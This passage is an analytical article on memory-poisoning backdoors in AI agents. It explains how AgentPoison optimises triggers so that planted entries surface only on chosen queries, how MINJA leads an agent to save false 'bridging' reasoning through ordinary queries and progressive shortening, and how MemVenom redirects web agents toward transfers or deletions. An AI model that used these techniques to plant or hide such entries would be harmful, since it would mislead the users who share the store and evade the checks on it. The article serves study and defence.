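# Dormant content in AI agent memory: what retrieval-triggered poisoning attacks show

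## What does it mean for an agent's memory to hold dormant content?

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as a browser, a calendar or a payment system, usually over many steps or sessions. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers attach a memory store to let the agent build on earlier work. The store includes any knowledge base the agent consults and text that the agent or its software saves between tasks, such as facts about a user, notes on what worked and records of finished jobs. An agent with a large store usually reads only a few items, called entries, for any one task, so an entry can sit unread for months and then affect a single decision.

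Security researchers have built attacks on this arrangement. In memory poisoning, an attacker writes an entry, or causes the agent to write it, and the entry has no effect until a query with a particular feature, called the trigger, retrieves it. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, an ordinary word or a topic. The agent behaves normally on clean queries, which are those without the trigger. The same thing can happen without an attacker, because agents also save entries during ordinary work, and some of these are wrong, out of date or true only of the case they came from.

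How little can a planted entry affect an agent before its trigger appears, and how long does the entry last in the store? Do entries that nobody planted, and that the agent seldom reads, change rare decisions in the same way? Any answer has to distinguish whether a memory store can hold dormant content, whether ordinary stores do, and how often that content changes what an agent does. The first is by far the easiest to show, since an experimenter can plant an entry and then send the query that triggers it.

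### Writing, retrieving and using an entry

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes the working of agent memory with two equations. Leaving out the terms for goals and rewards, they are:

action = π(x, R(M, x))

new M = U(M, x, action, outcome)

Here x is the current input, M is the memory store, R reads from the store, π is the language model, and U writes to the store and tidies it. M appears in both lines because what the agent does now affects what it stores, and what it stores affects what it does later. This is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

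Agents write to memory in several ways. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three. The simplest saves raw chunks of conversation, three turns at a time. In the second, a model extracts separate facts from each session and decides whether to add each one, use it to update an older fact, or drop it as redundant. The third compresses each session into a one-paragraph summary. Some agents choose for themselves what to keep. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, saves notes on build commands, debugging and user preferences when it judges that they would be useful in a future conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

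Retrieval is the step that chooses entries for the present query. The usual method relies on embeddings. An encoder, which is a separate model, turns each text into a vector (1,536 numbers long in the study by Yuan and colleagues) such that texts of similar meaning lie close together. *A-MEM* (2025), which describes one such memory system, sets out the steps. The system encodes the query with the same encoder it used for the entries, and then computes the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and that of every entry i:

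similarity(q, i) = (e_q · e_i) / (|e_q| |e_i|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system ranks all entries by this number and puts the k highest into the prompt. Yuan and colleagues set k to 5. They call cosine similarity the default in most deployed memory systems, and *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, treats similarity-based retrieval as the dominant approach.

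The system selects entries by rank and, in this plain form, sets no minimum score, so it returns k entries even when nothing in the store is relevant to the query. In the cosine runs by Yuan and colleagues, a second model judged only 21% to 26% of the retrieved entries relevant. An entry's rank also depends on the other entries, so one that comes third in a small store may come thirtieth in a large one. Averaged over the whole store, the share of queries that retrieve a given entry is k divided by the number of entries. With k = 5 and 1,000 entries, that is 0.5%, and because popular entries are retrieved more often than this, many others are retrieved less often. Any large store read this way must therefore contain entries that the model seldom sees. We can't tell from this calculation whether those entries would change a decision if the model did see them.

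The entries closest in meaning to a query are also not always the ones the task needs. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all. In one case from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, the store holds the fact that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question is whether she would write from a distant resort. Retrieval returns a vaguer entry about "certain visits to places", so the stored fact has no effect on the answer, and the model says that she might.

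Some systems use more than embeddings to retrieve entries. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes designs that follow links from the best matches to connected notes, so an entry can surface because a neighbour matched the query. It also describes designs in which the model writes its own search queries, so an entry surfaces only if the model writes one that matches it.

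The retrieved text then goes into the prompt beside the user's request, while the model's weights, which were set in training, do not change. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who built the poisoning attack AgentPoison, write this step as action = LLM(query, retrieved entries), where the entries serve as worked examples for the model to follow. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembles the output in that record, a tendency it calls experience-following.

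An experiment in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how strong the effect can be when tools change. Six models did tasks on a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. When the documentation did not explain what the value meant, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time. Agents that had just completed a similar task succeeded every time if it was on the same version, but only 23% of the time if it was on the other version. Even when the tool definition listed a field's new name or new values, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 49% of tasks. The same models ran in every condition, so the text of the earlier task made the difference. That text was in the same conversation as the final task, so these figures did not involve retrieval,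 but Xu and colleagues report the same failure with memory files and retrieved notes.

### Memory that is always in the prompt

Many systems skip retrieval for at least part of the store. Letta, a widely used agent framework, places certain blocks of text at the front of every prompt, where they are "always visible", according to its documentation page *Memory blocks (core memory)*. Older messages and long-term notes stay outside the prompt, and the agent reaches them with the search tools listed in Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*. *Mem-α* (2025) describes a similar split between a core summary of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which always stays in the prompt, and separate stores of facts and events. The system in *Memory OS of AI Agent* (2025) retrieves the ten closest entries from its knowledge base about the user but always uses the whole user profile.

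An entry in the fixed part has a retrieval rate of 100%, so if it has no effect on a task, the model must have ignored it. This is correct when the entry is irrelevant, as when it concerns refunds and the task concerns shipping, but the model sometimes overlooks an entry that applies. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code reads the user's instruction file in every session but may not follow it strictly, and that longer files reduce adherence. An entry in the fixed part is better called quiet than dormant, because anyone who inspects the prompt for any task will find it there.

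A single file can hold both dormant content and content that is always loaded. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, at the start of each session, and opens its more detailed topic files only when it needs them. A note on line 190 is therefore in every prompt. If newer notes push it down to line 210, it no longer loads automatically, although nobody has edited it. Users of Claude Code can also make content dormant on purpose by writing a rule that loads only when the agent reads files whose paths match a given pattern. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and looks for context when that is likely to help.

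### Dormancy as a rate

A memory entry changes what an agent does only if retrieval selects it and the model acts on it during the same query. A dormant entry is a stored entry that would meet both conditions on some kind of query but meets neither on almost all queries. Dormant entries aren't necessarily harmful. A correct note about the year-end accounts, for example, should stay unretrieved during the eleven months when it isn't relevant.

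Each condition has its own rate. The retrieval rate is the share of queries of a given kind for which retrieval selects the entry. The usage rate is the share of those retrievals in which the agent acts on it, and measuring it takes a comparison with what the agent would have done without the entry. Together with the make-up of the traffic, they give the activation rate, the share of all queries on which the entry both surfaces and has its effect:

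activation rate = sum over kinds of query of (share of traffic × retrieval rate × usage rate)

Suppose a customer-service agent has a memory entry about large refunds, and 0.5% of its tasks concern large refunds. The agent retrieves the entry in 90% of those tasks and acts on it in 80% of the retrievals. If the entry is never retrieved for other tasks, its activation rate is 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0036, or 0.36% of all tasks, which is low enough for a modest test to miss. Yet the agent acts on the entry in 72% of large-refund tasks. The calculation is the same whether the entry requires the agent to ask a manager first or lets it skip that step.

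The sum in the formula matters because there are so many clean queries. Suppose, still in the invented example, that retrieval also selects the entry on 2% of the other tasks and that the agent acts on it in a fifth of those retrievals. This adds 0.995 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.40%, which is more than the refunds contribute. An entry that is rarely retrieved on clean queries can therefore still affect the agent more often without its trigger than with it, and it would no longer be very dormant. To show that an entry is dormant, a researcher has to measure how often it is retrieved and how often the agent then acts on it, on clean queries as well as triggered ones.

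Published figures often leave out some of the probabilities that must be multiplied to get an activation rate. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a rate of activation under favourable conditions is not an end-to-end attack rate. They report results for InjecMEM, an attack that uses a single interaction to plant an entry that responds to a topic. The attack succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the entry was retrieved, but the joint rate of retrieval and success was 35.6%. If both figures come from the same set of queries, the entry was retrieved about 46% of the time. Calculating an activation rate also requires an estimate of how much of the agent's traffic touches the topic. For planted entries, the calculation must also include the chance that the agent stores the entry.

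### Forgotten entries, harmless entries and backdoors

Content is forgotten when its entry has been removed from the store or a rewrite has dropped the part that mattered, so no query can retrieve it. Du gives the example of an agent that repeatedly summarises its own history. An instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive one round of summarising but be gone by the third. The agent then makes the call because the instruction is missing. ChatGPT's controls also distinguish dormant from forgotten content. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place, whereas deleting a saved memory stops its use in later personalisation. OpenAI adds that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that ChatGPT made from it, so a user may believe that information is gone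 when it is only dormant.

Other entries are retrieved but don't change the answer. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each of 1,540 questions twice, once with five retrieved entries and once without. The answer stayed the same for 6.6% to 29.2% of questions, depending on how the system wrote and retrieved its memory. The highest figure came from keyword matching over extracted facts, where only about a tenth of the retrieved entries were relevant, so the model had little to use. These results come from one model and one benchmark, and they describe five entries at once, so they are a poor estimate of how often any single entry is used. They do show that counting retrievals would overstate how often memory changes an answer.

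A dormant planted entry most closely resembles a backdoor in a model's weights, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves when it meets a trigger and acts normally otherwise. From the outside, the two can look identical. Chen and colleagues stress that their memory attack needs no additional training, so it takes less compute. A backdoor is present in every agent that runs on the model, whereas a planted entry stays in one store, even if the model is used elsewhere or the developer replaces it. The store's owner can usually read the entry and delete it, although copies may survive in summaries that the agent wrote from it. The distinction is less clear in a few designs. Lin and colleagues describe a system called MemT-1.0 that keeps its memory as a matrix of numbers and updates the matrix while the trained weights stay fixed. This memory changes with experience,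 as a text store does, but nobody can find a suspicious entry by reading it.

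## How does AgentPoison make planted entries surface only on a trigger?

AgentPoison, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in July 2024, uses an agent's memory as a backdoor. The attacker plants a few entries that are meant to enter the prompt only when a query contains a chosen phrase. Chen and colleagues call it the first backdoor attack on agents through their memory or knowledge base. Researchers had already shown how to plant texts that a search system would retrieve, either for as many queries as possible or only for queries that contain a chosen word.

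### Planted texts before AgentPoison

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds texts to a collection to make a search system rank them among its top results. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced the attack for systems that rank texts by their embeddings. With up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, it succeeded more than half the time even against the retrievers that seemed harder to fool. The same passages also worked for unseen queries in other fields, such as financial documents and online forums. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) explains that the attacker writes a small set of passages that lie close to a set of training queries and expects them to lie close to new queries too. The attacker gains from every additional query that retrieves these passages, so they are not meant to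 stay dormant.

Repeating a trigger word in a planted text does not reliably make the text surface when a query contains that word. *Phantom* (2024), an attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, tested this method as a baseline with three triggers, and the handmade passages never reached the top five results. A well-trained retriever compares the overall meaning of a passage with that of the query, and one shared word changes the overall meaning very little. *Phantom* therefore optimises the wording of the planted passage for a given trigger word, whereas AgentPoison uses an automated search to find a trigger that moves the query's embedding a long way.

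### Access and aims

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few entries to the victim's memory store, which could happen if a third party hosts the store or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They also assume that the attacker can inspect the encoder and so calculate how a change of wording moves an embedding. This second assumption matters less in practice, because triggers they optimised on one encoder generally worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder available only through an API. Triggers transferred better between encoders with similar training.

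Write access is the more contested assumption. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MemPoison* that an attacker can usually reach an agent only by talking to it. Later attacks, such as MINJA, plant their entries through ordinary interaction with the agent. The trigger must also get into the victim's query. In the AgentPoison experiments, the researchers inserted it themselves, so the success rates apply only to queries that contain the trigger. They don't estimate how often a real user's query would contain it.

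Each entry in these stores pairs a key, which is an earlier query, with a value, which records how the agent dealt with it. Retrieval compares the new query only with the keys. A planted entry's key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, and its value links the trigger to the action the attacker wants, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent.

Write t for the trigger, q + t for a query with the trigger inserted, and R(q) for the entries that the poisoned store returns for q. The attacker's two aims are then:

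with the trigger: maximise the share of queries for which LLM(q + t, R(q + t)) = target action

without the trigger: maximise the share of queries for which LLM(q, R(q)) = normal action

The second aim separates AgentPoison from corpus poisoning, which degrades the whole system. But this aim concerns the agent's output, so an attacker could achieve it even if the system often retrieved planted entries for clean queries, as long as the model ignored them.

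### The four losses

Optimising both aims directly is difficult because the trigger affects both what the system retrieves and what the model does with it. Chen and colleagues replace the aims with four losses, quantities for the search to minimise. Let E(x) be the embedding of text x, and let q_j be the queries in a sample of ordinary queries. Let c_n be the centres of clusters formed from the embeddings of the store's clean keys.

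uniqueness loss = − average over j and n of |E(q_j + t) − c_n|

compactness loss = average over j of |E(q_j + t) − m|, where m is the mean of the E(q_j + t)

target loss = − average over j of p(target action | q_j + t, R(q_j + t))

coherence loss = − average over tokens i of log p(token i | the tokens before it)

The minus sign in the uniqueness loss means that the loss falls as triggered queries move away from the clean clusters. The compactness loss falls as triggered queries move closer together, whatever the rest of each query is about. The target loss is lower when the model is more likely to take the target action after reading the retrieved entries. The coherence loss comes from a small language model, GPT-2, and is lower when the query still reads as fluent text with the trigger in it. The search minimises

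uniqueness loss + λ × compactness loss

where λ sets the balance between the two, while it tries to keep the target and coherence losses below fixed limits. It starts from a phrase that suits the agent's task and changes the phrase a token at a time.

The triangle inequality shows why a tight and remote cluster serves both aims. Suppose that every text containing the trigger has an embedding within distance r of the point m, and that every clean query and clean entry is at least D away from m. A triggered query and a planted entry are then at most 2r apart, while the triggered query is at least D − r from any clean entry. If D is greater than 3r, every planted entry is closer to the triggered query than any clean entry is, so the planted entries take the top places. A clean query is at least D − r from any planted entry. As long as it has k clean entries nearer than that, no planted entry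 enters its prompt. (For embeddings of equal length, ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity.)

A small r and a large D therefore make triggered queries retrieve planted entries more reliably and other queries retrieve them less often. Both are needed, because a tight cluster among the clean entries would let nearby clean queries retrieve planted entries. If the cluster were far from the clean entries but scattered, a triggered query might be closer to some clean entries than to the planted ones, and the attacker would need many more planted entries to cover the gaps.

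Real embeddings only approximate this picture, and the uniqueness loss is looser than the condition on D. The loss favors a large average distance from the clusters, so a trigger can score well even if it lies close to one of them. The search also uses only a sample of queries, so clean queries of a kind missing from that sample could fall nearer to the planted entries than the attacker intended. Wang and colleagues use much the same geometry in their 2026 attack. One loss draws texts with the trigger into a tight cluster, and a margin-based loss keeps that cluster apart from benign texts.

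### Experiments on three agents

Chen and colleagues attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. The driving agent, Agent-Driver, had a memory of 23,000 past experiences, to which they added 20 planted entries. The question-answering agent consulted 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, to which they added four planted passages. EHRAgent, which manages health records, normally starts with only four stored experiences, and almost every attack method succeeded against a store that small. To make the test harder, Chen and colleagues added 700 more experiences before planting two entries. The planted entries made up about 0.3% of the store, more than the poisoning rate of under 0.1% that the paper claims for all three agents.

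Each agent ran with GPT-3.5 and with a version of LLaMA3, and each of those with two kinds of encoder, for twelve combinations in all. The test sets held 250, 229 and 100 cases. Both language models are now old, which limits what we can infer about how a current model would use a planted entry. Their age matters less for retrieval, which depends on the encoder.

The results use four measures:

- Retrieval success is the share of triggered queries for which every retrieved entry is a planted one.
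- Action success is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action.
- End-to-end success is the share of triggered queries that end in the harmful outcome, such as a dangerous change in the car's path or a command to delete data.
- Clean accuracy is the share of queries without the trigger for which the agent's action is correct.

Across the twelve combinations, retrieval success averaged 81.2%, action success 59.4% and end-to-end success 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure but is well above the end-to-end figure.

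Retrieval success is a strict measure because it requires every retrieved entry to be a planted one. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that some agents filter the retrieved entries before use, so an attacker can be sure of success only if all the retrieved entries are planted. They also report an average retrieval success of 62.0% with a single planted entry in the store. A single entry can meet the strict requirement only if the agent retrieves just one entry, so that result must come from a run with k = 1 or from a looser count.

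The end-to-end success rate can be much higher than the product of the retrieval and action success rates. In one LLaMA3 version of the health-record agent, retrieval success was 96.7% and action success 7.7%, which multiply to about 7%, yet end-to-end success was 68.9%. The agent evidently often issued the deletion command without first writing the reasoning step that counts as the target action. For the question-answering agent, end-to-end success means a wrong or unhelpful answer, and the rate ranged from 58.6% to 72.5%. Some of those answers would probably have been wrong anyway, since between a third and just over half of the agent's answers were wrong with no attack.

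### Silence as a product of the optimisation

Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.74% on clean queries, which matches their twelve results only if every gain is counted as zero. The plain average is a loss of 0.03 percentage points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3. The planted entries are unlikely to have improved the agents, so changes of this size are mostly noise. At 91% accuracy on 250 cases, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Any loss of accuracy on clean queries was therefore too small for these tests to detect, so the planted entries may never surface on those queries or may occasionally do so.

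The more informative evidence comes from AgentPoison's tests removing one loss at a time, which used GPT-3.5 and one kind of encoder. Each cell below gives retrieval success on triggered queries, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Version | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 91.6 | – / 66.7 | – / 73.0 |
| Full AgentPoison | 80.0 / 91.1 | 65.5 / 65.7 | 98.9 / 72.9 |
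| Without uniqueness loss | 57.4 / 87.8 | 25.5 / 57.1 | 65.6 / 65.6 |
| Without compactness loss | 63.0 / 90.1 | 38.6 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 72.5 |

Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval success for the driving agent fell from 80.0% to 57.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.8%. That drop in clean accuracy is about eight cases in 250, which could be chance on its own, but the drops for the other two agents were larger, at 8.6 and 7.3 points. Removing the compactness loss also reduced retrieval success but lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues write that clean accuracy is more sensitive to compactness, but in their results, removing the uniqueness loss lowered it more for all three agents.

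AgentPoison makes each planted key by adding a trigger to an ordinary query. If the trigger moves the query's embedding only slightly, the key stays close to ordinary queries, and retrieval will select it for clean queries that resemble it. The uniqueness loss pushes the key's embedding away from those of ordinary queries.

Attacks without such a term did worse on clean queries. When Chen and colleagues adapted corpus poisoning to the same three agents, clean accuracy fell in all twelve combinations, by 6.0 points on average, and retrieval success averaged 58%. Three other ways of producing a trigger lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points on average. One of these used a phrase of rare words written by a language model, so an unusual trigger was not enough to keep the planted entries from affecting clean queries.

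### The trigger as a region of meaning

AgentPoison's planted entries can still surface when the trigger is altered. Chen and colleagues changed the trigger in the query and left the planted entries as they were. On the driving agent, retrieval success was 80.0% with the original trigger, 78.4% with one extra word inside it, and 66.0% when GPT-3.5 rephrased it and kept its meaning. Adding three random letters lowered retrieval success the most, to 46.9%. The researchers explain that stray letters can change more than three tokens and so alter the meaning completely.

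The trigger is therefore better described as a region in the space of meanings than as an exact string. Any query whose embedding is close enough to the planted keys will retrieve the planted entries. This makes the attack more robust, since the victim doesn't have to reproduce the attacker's wording. But a user could also retrieve a planted entry by accident, with a query that has a similar meaning. How often this happens depends on how many ordinary queries fall near the region. The uniqueness loss keeps the two apart only to the extent that the sampled queries represent ordinary ones.

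Triggers tolerated rewording better on some agents than on others. In a separate test of a possible defence, Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase the whole query, including the trigger. Retrieval success on the driving agent hardly changed, at 78.4%. On the health-record agent it fell from 98.9% to 34.0%, and end-to-end success fell from 58.3% to 17.0%. The health-record trigger was only two tokens long, so the rephrasing model may often have dropped it or replaced it with something unrelated. When the researchers rephrased only that trigger, retrieval success was still 85.1%.

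### Why clean accuracy is an indirect measure

Clean accuracy suggests that a planted entry rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, but dormancy, as defined earlier, depends on how often retrieval selects the entry and how often the agent then acts on it. An agent can answer a clean query correctly because retrieval didn't select the entry, because the model read it and ignored it, or because following it happened to give the right answer. Accuracy can also stay level when an entry spoils some answers and corrects about as many others.

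For the driving agent, for example, Chen and colleagues tried to make the planted entries harder to spot by taking genuine records in which the car had been right to stop and adding only the trigger. If retrieval selects one of these for a clean query, the model receives what looks like an ordinary, sensible driving record. That record might well do no harm, so even frequent retrieval on clean queries could leave accuracy unchanged.

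A direct measure counts what retrieval returns. *MemoryGraft* (2025), an attack that plants records of supposedly successful tasks, defines one for a set of ordinary queries:

poisoned retrieval proportion = planted entries retrieved / all entries retrieved

That attack has no trigger, and its designers want the proportion to be high. For a dormant entry, it should be close to zero on clean queries and high on triggered ones. The proportion can understate exposure because it counts entries rather than queries. If an agent retrieves five entries for each query and exactly one is always planted, the proportion is 20%, although planted text reaches the model on every query.

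### Recall with and without the trigger in web agents

In June 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *MemVenom* counted how often web agents retrieved planted memories. These agents look at a screenshot of the current page, retrieve related memories and choose the next action, such as a click. The memories can contain text and images, with links between related items. The trigger is a visual pattern in a fixed area of the page.

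Their objective for the trigger uses the same geometry as AgentPoison's. One term pulls screenshots that contain the trigger into a compact cluster. Two others push that cluster away from ordinary screenshots and from memories already in the store, and a fourth constrains how the trigger looks. A planted image from near the cluster's centre serves as the entry that matches the trigger. Links connect it to other entries that contain the attacker's goal and an instruction to prioritize memory over the user's request. Retrieval follows these links, so a linked entry can reach the prompt even if it doesn't resemble the page.

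Zhang and colleagues tested three web-agent frameworks with four models, including GPT-5.4, and four harmful goals. The goals were to visit a decoy page, submit a piece of private data, transfer money and delete a file. All the harmful steps took place on local test pages with invented data. They define three rates with R for the event that retrieval returns at least one planted memory and A for the event that the agent carries out the attacker's goal:

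recall = P(R)

action after recall = P(A given R)

end-to-end success = P(R and A)

The first two correspond to the retrieval and usage rates on triggered queries, except that P(A given R) includes no comparison with an agent that lacks the entry.

With the trigger on the page, recall was between 90.67% and 100% in 47 of the 48 combinations of framework, model and goal. The exception was GPT-5.4 in one framework with the private-data goal, at 53.57%. These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentPoison's 81.2%, because one planted memory among those retrieved is enough to count here, whereas Chen and colleagues required all of them to be planted.

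The agents' actions after recall varied much more. GPT-5.4 carried out the decoy-page goal after every recall in one framework. In another framework, where recall was 97.30%, it made the money transfer after only 29.41% of recalls.

Zhang and colleagues plot recall on pages without the trigger as they vary k and the number of planted memories. They describe it as low, with planted memories "rarely retrieved", but state no rate in their text. This is more direct evidence than clean accuracy that planted memories stay dormant, though it is too imprecise to calculate an activation rate, which depends heavily on how often clean pages retrieve planted memories when those pages make up most of the traffic.

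The number of memories retrieved, k, matters because a planted memory that ranks twelfth for a clean page enters the prompt when the agent retrieves twenty memories but not when it retrieves five. The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026), which shares only its name with the attack by Wang and colleagues, includes a class of dormant records that need a trigger. *MemPoison* notes that a larger k gives poisoned memories more chance to enter the prompt. In the web-agent tests, recall without the trigger stayed low as k varied.

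Zhang and colleagues also adapted older attacks to their web agents. An adapted AgentPoison reached a recall of 90.20% to 98.49% with the trigger, so the method carries over from text to screenshots. Adapted corpus poisoning reached only 47.25% to 69.28%, and it raised the recall of planted memories on clean pages. That increase, measured by counting retrievals, supports the earlier inference from clean accuracy.

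Without the entry that matches the trigger, recall of the other planted memories was 0.00%, even with the trigger on the page. Memories planted at random were hardly ever retrieved either. A text that resembles none of the agent's queries can evidently stay out of the prompt easily. The optimisation was necessary to keep planted memories out of the prompt on clean pages while ensuring they were reliably retrieved on the trigger. Whether ordinary entries need optimisation to stay out of the prompt is a separate question.

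The usual check on normal performance was too coarse to add much. Zhang and colleagues compared how often the agents completed the user's own task before and after poisoning. The scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, or very nearly, which suggests 17 tasks per comparison. With that many tasks, a single task changes the score by almost six points. After poisoning, the score was lower in three of twelve comparisons, unchanged in four and higher in five, with gains of up to 17.65 points. Even before poisoning, repeated scores for the same framework differed by as much as 17.65 points. A test of this size could not detect a planted memory that spoiled one clean task in fifty.

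## Can an ordinary word serve as the trigger?

AgentPoison works only if its optimised trigger is in the victim's query, and few users would type such a phrase by chance. In *MEMSAD*, a study of defences against memory poisoning, Gowda (2026) found that planted entries reached the agent on every test query that contained the trigger, but on only a quarter of queries without it. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that users already type, such as a patient's number or a drug name.

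*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, March 2025) presents such an attack, called MINJA. The attacker only sends queries, as any user would, and the agent writes the harmful records into its own memory. When a different user later makes a normal request that contains the chosen term, the agent retrieves those records and imitates them.

### How the agent comes to write harmful records

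MINJA's attacker cannot edit the memory store or change anyone else's query. The attack needs a store that several users share, so that a record from one person's session can serve as an example in another's. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the workplace chat service Slack that serves everyone in a channel and accumulates context for the channel as a whole. If each user has a separate store, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or otherwise pose as the victim.

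As with AgentPoison, each record pairs a query with the agent's reasoning, and retrieval compares only the queries. The attacker chooses a victim term v and a target term t, which for a medical agent might be two patient numbers. When a user asks about patient v, the agent should look up patient t instead and present the result as the answer. Write q(v) for a query that contains v, q(t) for the same query about t, and R for the correct reasoning about a query. A normal record and a planted one then look like this:

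normal record = (q(v), R(q(v)))

planted record = (q(v), bridging step + R(q(t)))

The bridging step is a false statement that connects the two terms, such as a claim that the hospital now keeps the first patient's data under the second patient's number. Without it, the agent would have no reason to answer a question about one patient with another's data. The bridging step comes first in the record's reasoning, so an agent that imitates the record makes the false connection first. The step mentions nothing specific to the query, so it can redirect any request about patient v.

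An agent would not write this step unprompted, so the attacker adds text to an ordinary query to lead the agent to make the false connection in its own reasoning, which it then saves. The saved query still contains the added text, which makes it less similar to a normal user's query and harder to retrieve. The attacker then uses progressive shortening, sending the query again several times with less added text each time. The agent keeps producing the false step because the earlier records serve as examples. The final query contains no added text, so its record pairs an ordinary query with harmful reasoning.

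### Tests on three agents

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents and four datasets. They connected EHRAgent, the health-record agent that Chen and colleagues had also attacked, to two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second agent, RAP, shopped in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products. Dong's team built the third agent themselves to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. EHRAgent ran on GPT-4, and the other two ran on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

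Each of the six settings had nine pairs of victim and target terms. The terms were patient numbers in MIMIC-III, drugs in eICU and products in Webshop. On MMLU, the victim term was a word in the question, such as "security", and the attack made the agent shift its answer four letters forward, for example from B to F.

For each pair, the researchers mixed 15 attack queries with 50 queries from simulated ordinary users, none of which concerned the victim term. They then tested the agent on 30 new queries that contained the term and 30 that did not. The MMLU tests used only ten attack queries, 30 ordinary ones and ten test queries of each kind. The averages over the nine pairs are below, with success rates in per cent and changes in clean accuracy in percentage points.

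| Agent and dataset | Model | Injection success | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 | −1.5 |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 | −0.7 |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 | −10.0 |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 | −10.0 |

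The agent produced the harmful reasoning for an average of 98.2% of attack queries (injection success). It followed the attacker's reasoning for an average of 76.8% of test queries containing the victim term (attack success). Attack success counts every such query, whether or not retrieval selected a planted record, so it combines the retrieval rate and the usage rate on triggered queries.

The attacker did not need to inspect the encoder, whereas AgentPoison assumes the attacker can, and results on EHRAgent were stable across six encoders. In a test with three pairs on eICU, removing progressive shortening lowered injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

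These stores were small and heavily poisoned. EHRAgent saves every query it handles, so 15 attack queries in five versions each would add about 75 planted records on MIMIC-III. The store held 54 other records, four of which were there from the start. In the AgentPoison tests, by contrast, planted entries made up less than 1% of the store.

On the hospital and shopping datasets, clean accuracy fell by less than two points on average. Results for single pairs ranged from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 10, or from four fewer correct answers in 30 to three more. These results are too coarse to detect a planted record that affects one clean query in a hundred. If one query in 1,000 contained the victim's number, the attack itself, at the MIMIC-III success rate of 57%, would add only 0.057 percentage points to the activation rate, which is far less than the effect on clean queries that the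 test could miss.

### The loss of accuracy on MMLU

The MMLU agent lost ten points on questions that did not contain the victim term. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of benign examples, since on average only about 3.2 of the five records retrieved for each of these questions were benign. The other 1.8, or 36%, must have been planted. Measured by what retrieval returned, the planted records were far from dormant.

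To test their explanation, the researchers varied the number of records the agent retrieved. The average loss was 11.1 points with two records, 10.0 with five and 4.4 with eight. The improvement supports the explanation only weakly, because each average covers 90 questions and going from five records to eight added only five correct answers. The reported losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also identical on all nine pairs, which would be surprising for two separate sets of measurements.

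In another of their checks, the model answered about 92% of the same questions correctly without any retrieved examples, so a shortage of good examples is unlikely to explain the whole loss. More probably, the planted examples misled the model, and additional benign ones partly offset their effect.

### Competition from correct records

A real store would contain more ordinary records than these tests did, so Dong and colleagues varied the number of benign queries and kept the number of attack queries fixed. They used three pairs per dataset. Attack success, in per cent, changed as follows.

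| Benign queries | MIMIC-III | eICU | Webshop (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9 | 95.6 | 98.9 |
| 50 | 61.1 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| 75 | 44.4 | 82.2 | 96.7 |
| 100 | 31.1 | 88.9 | 97.8 |

The attack lost more than half its effect on MIMIC-III but remained effective on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III queries are short and similarly structured across patients, which makes the planted records harder to retrieve. Part of the loss came earlier, at injection, where the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 100% to 82.2%.

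A simplified model of retrieval makes their explanation more precise. Treat each query as a question plus a term, as in "what was the first measured weight" plus a patient number. Let the squared distance between two embeddings be F if the questions differ, plus W if the terms differ. Now suppose a user asks a question about the victim that the attacker never asked. The distances from this query to its main competitors are:

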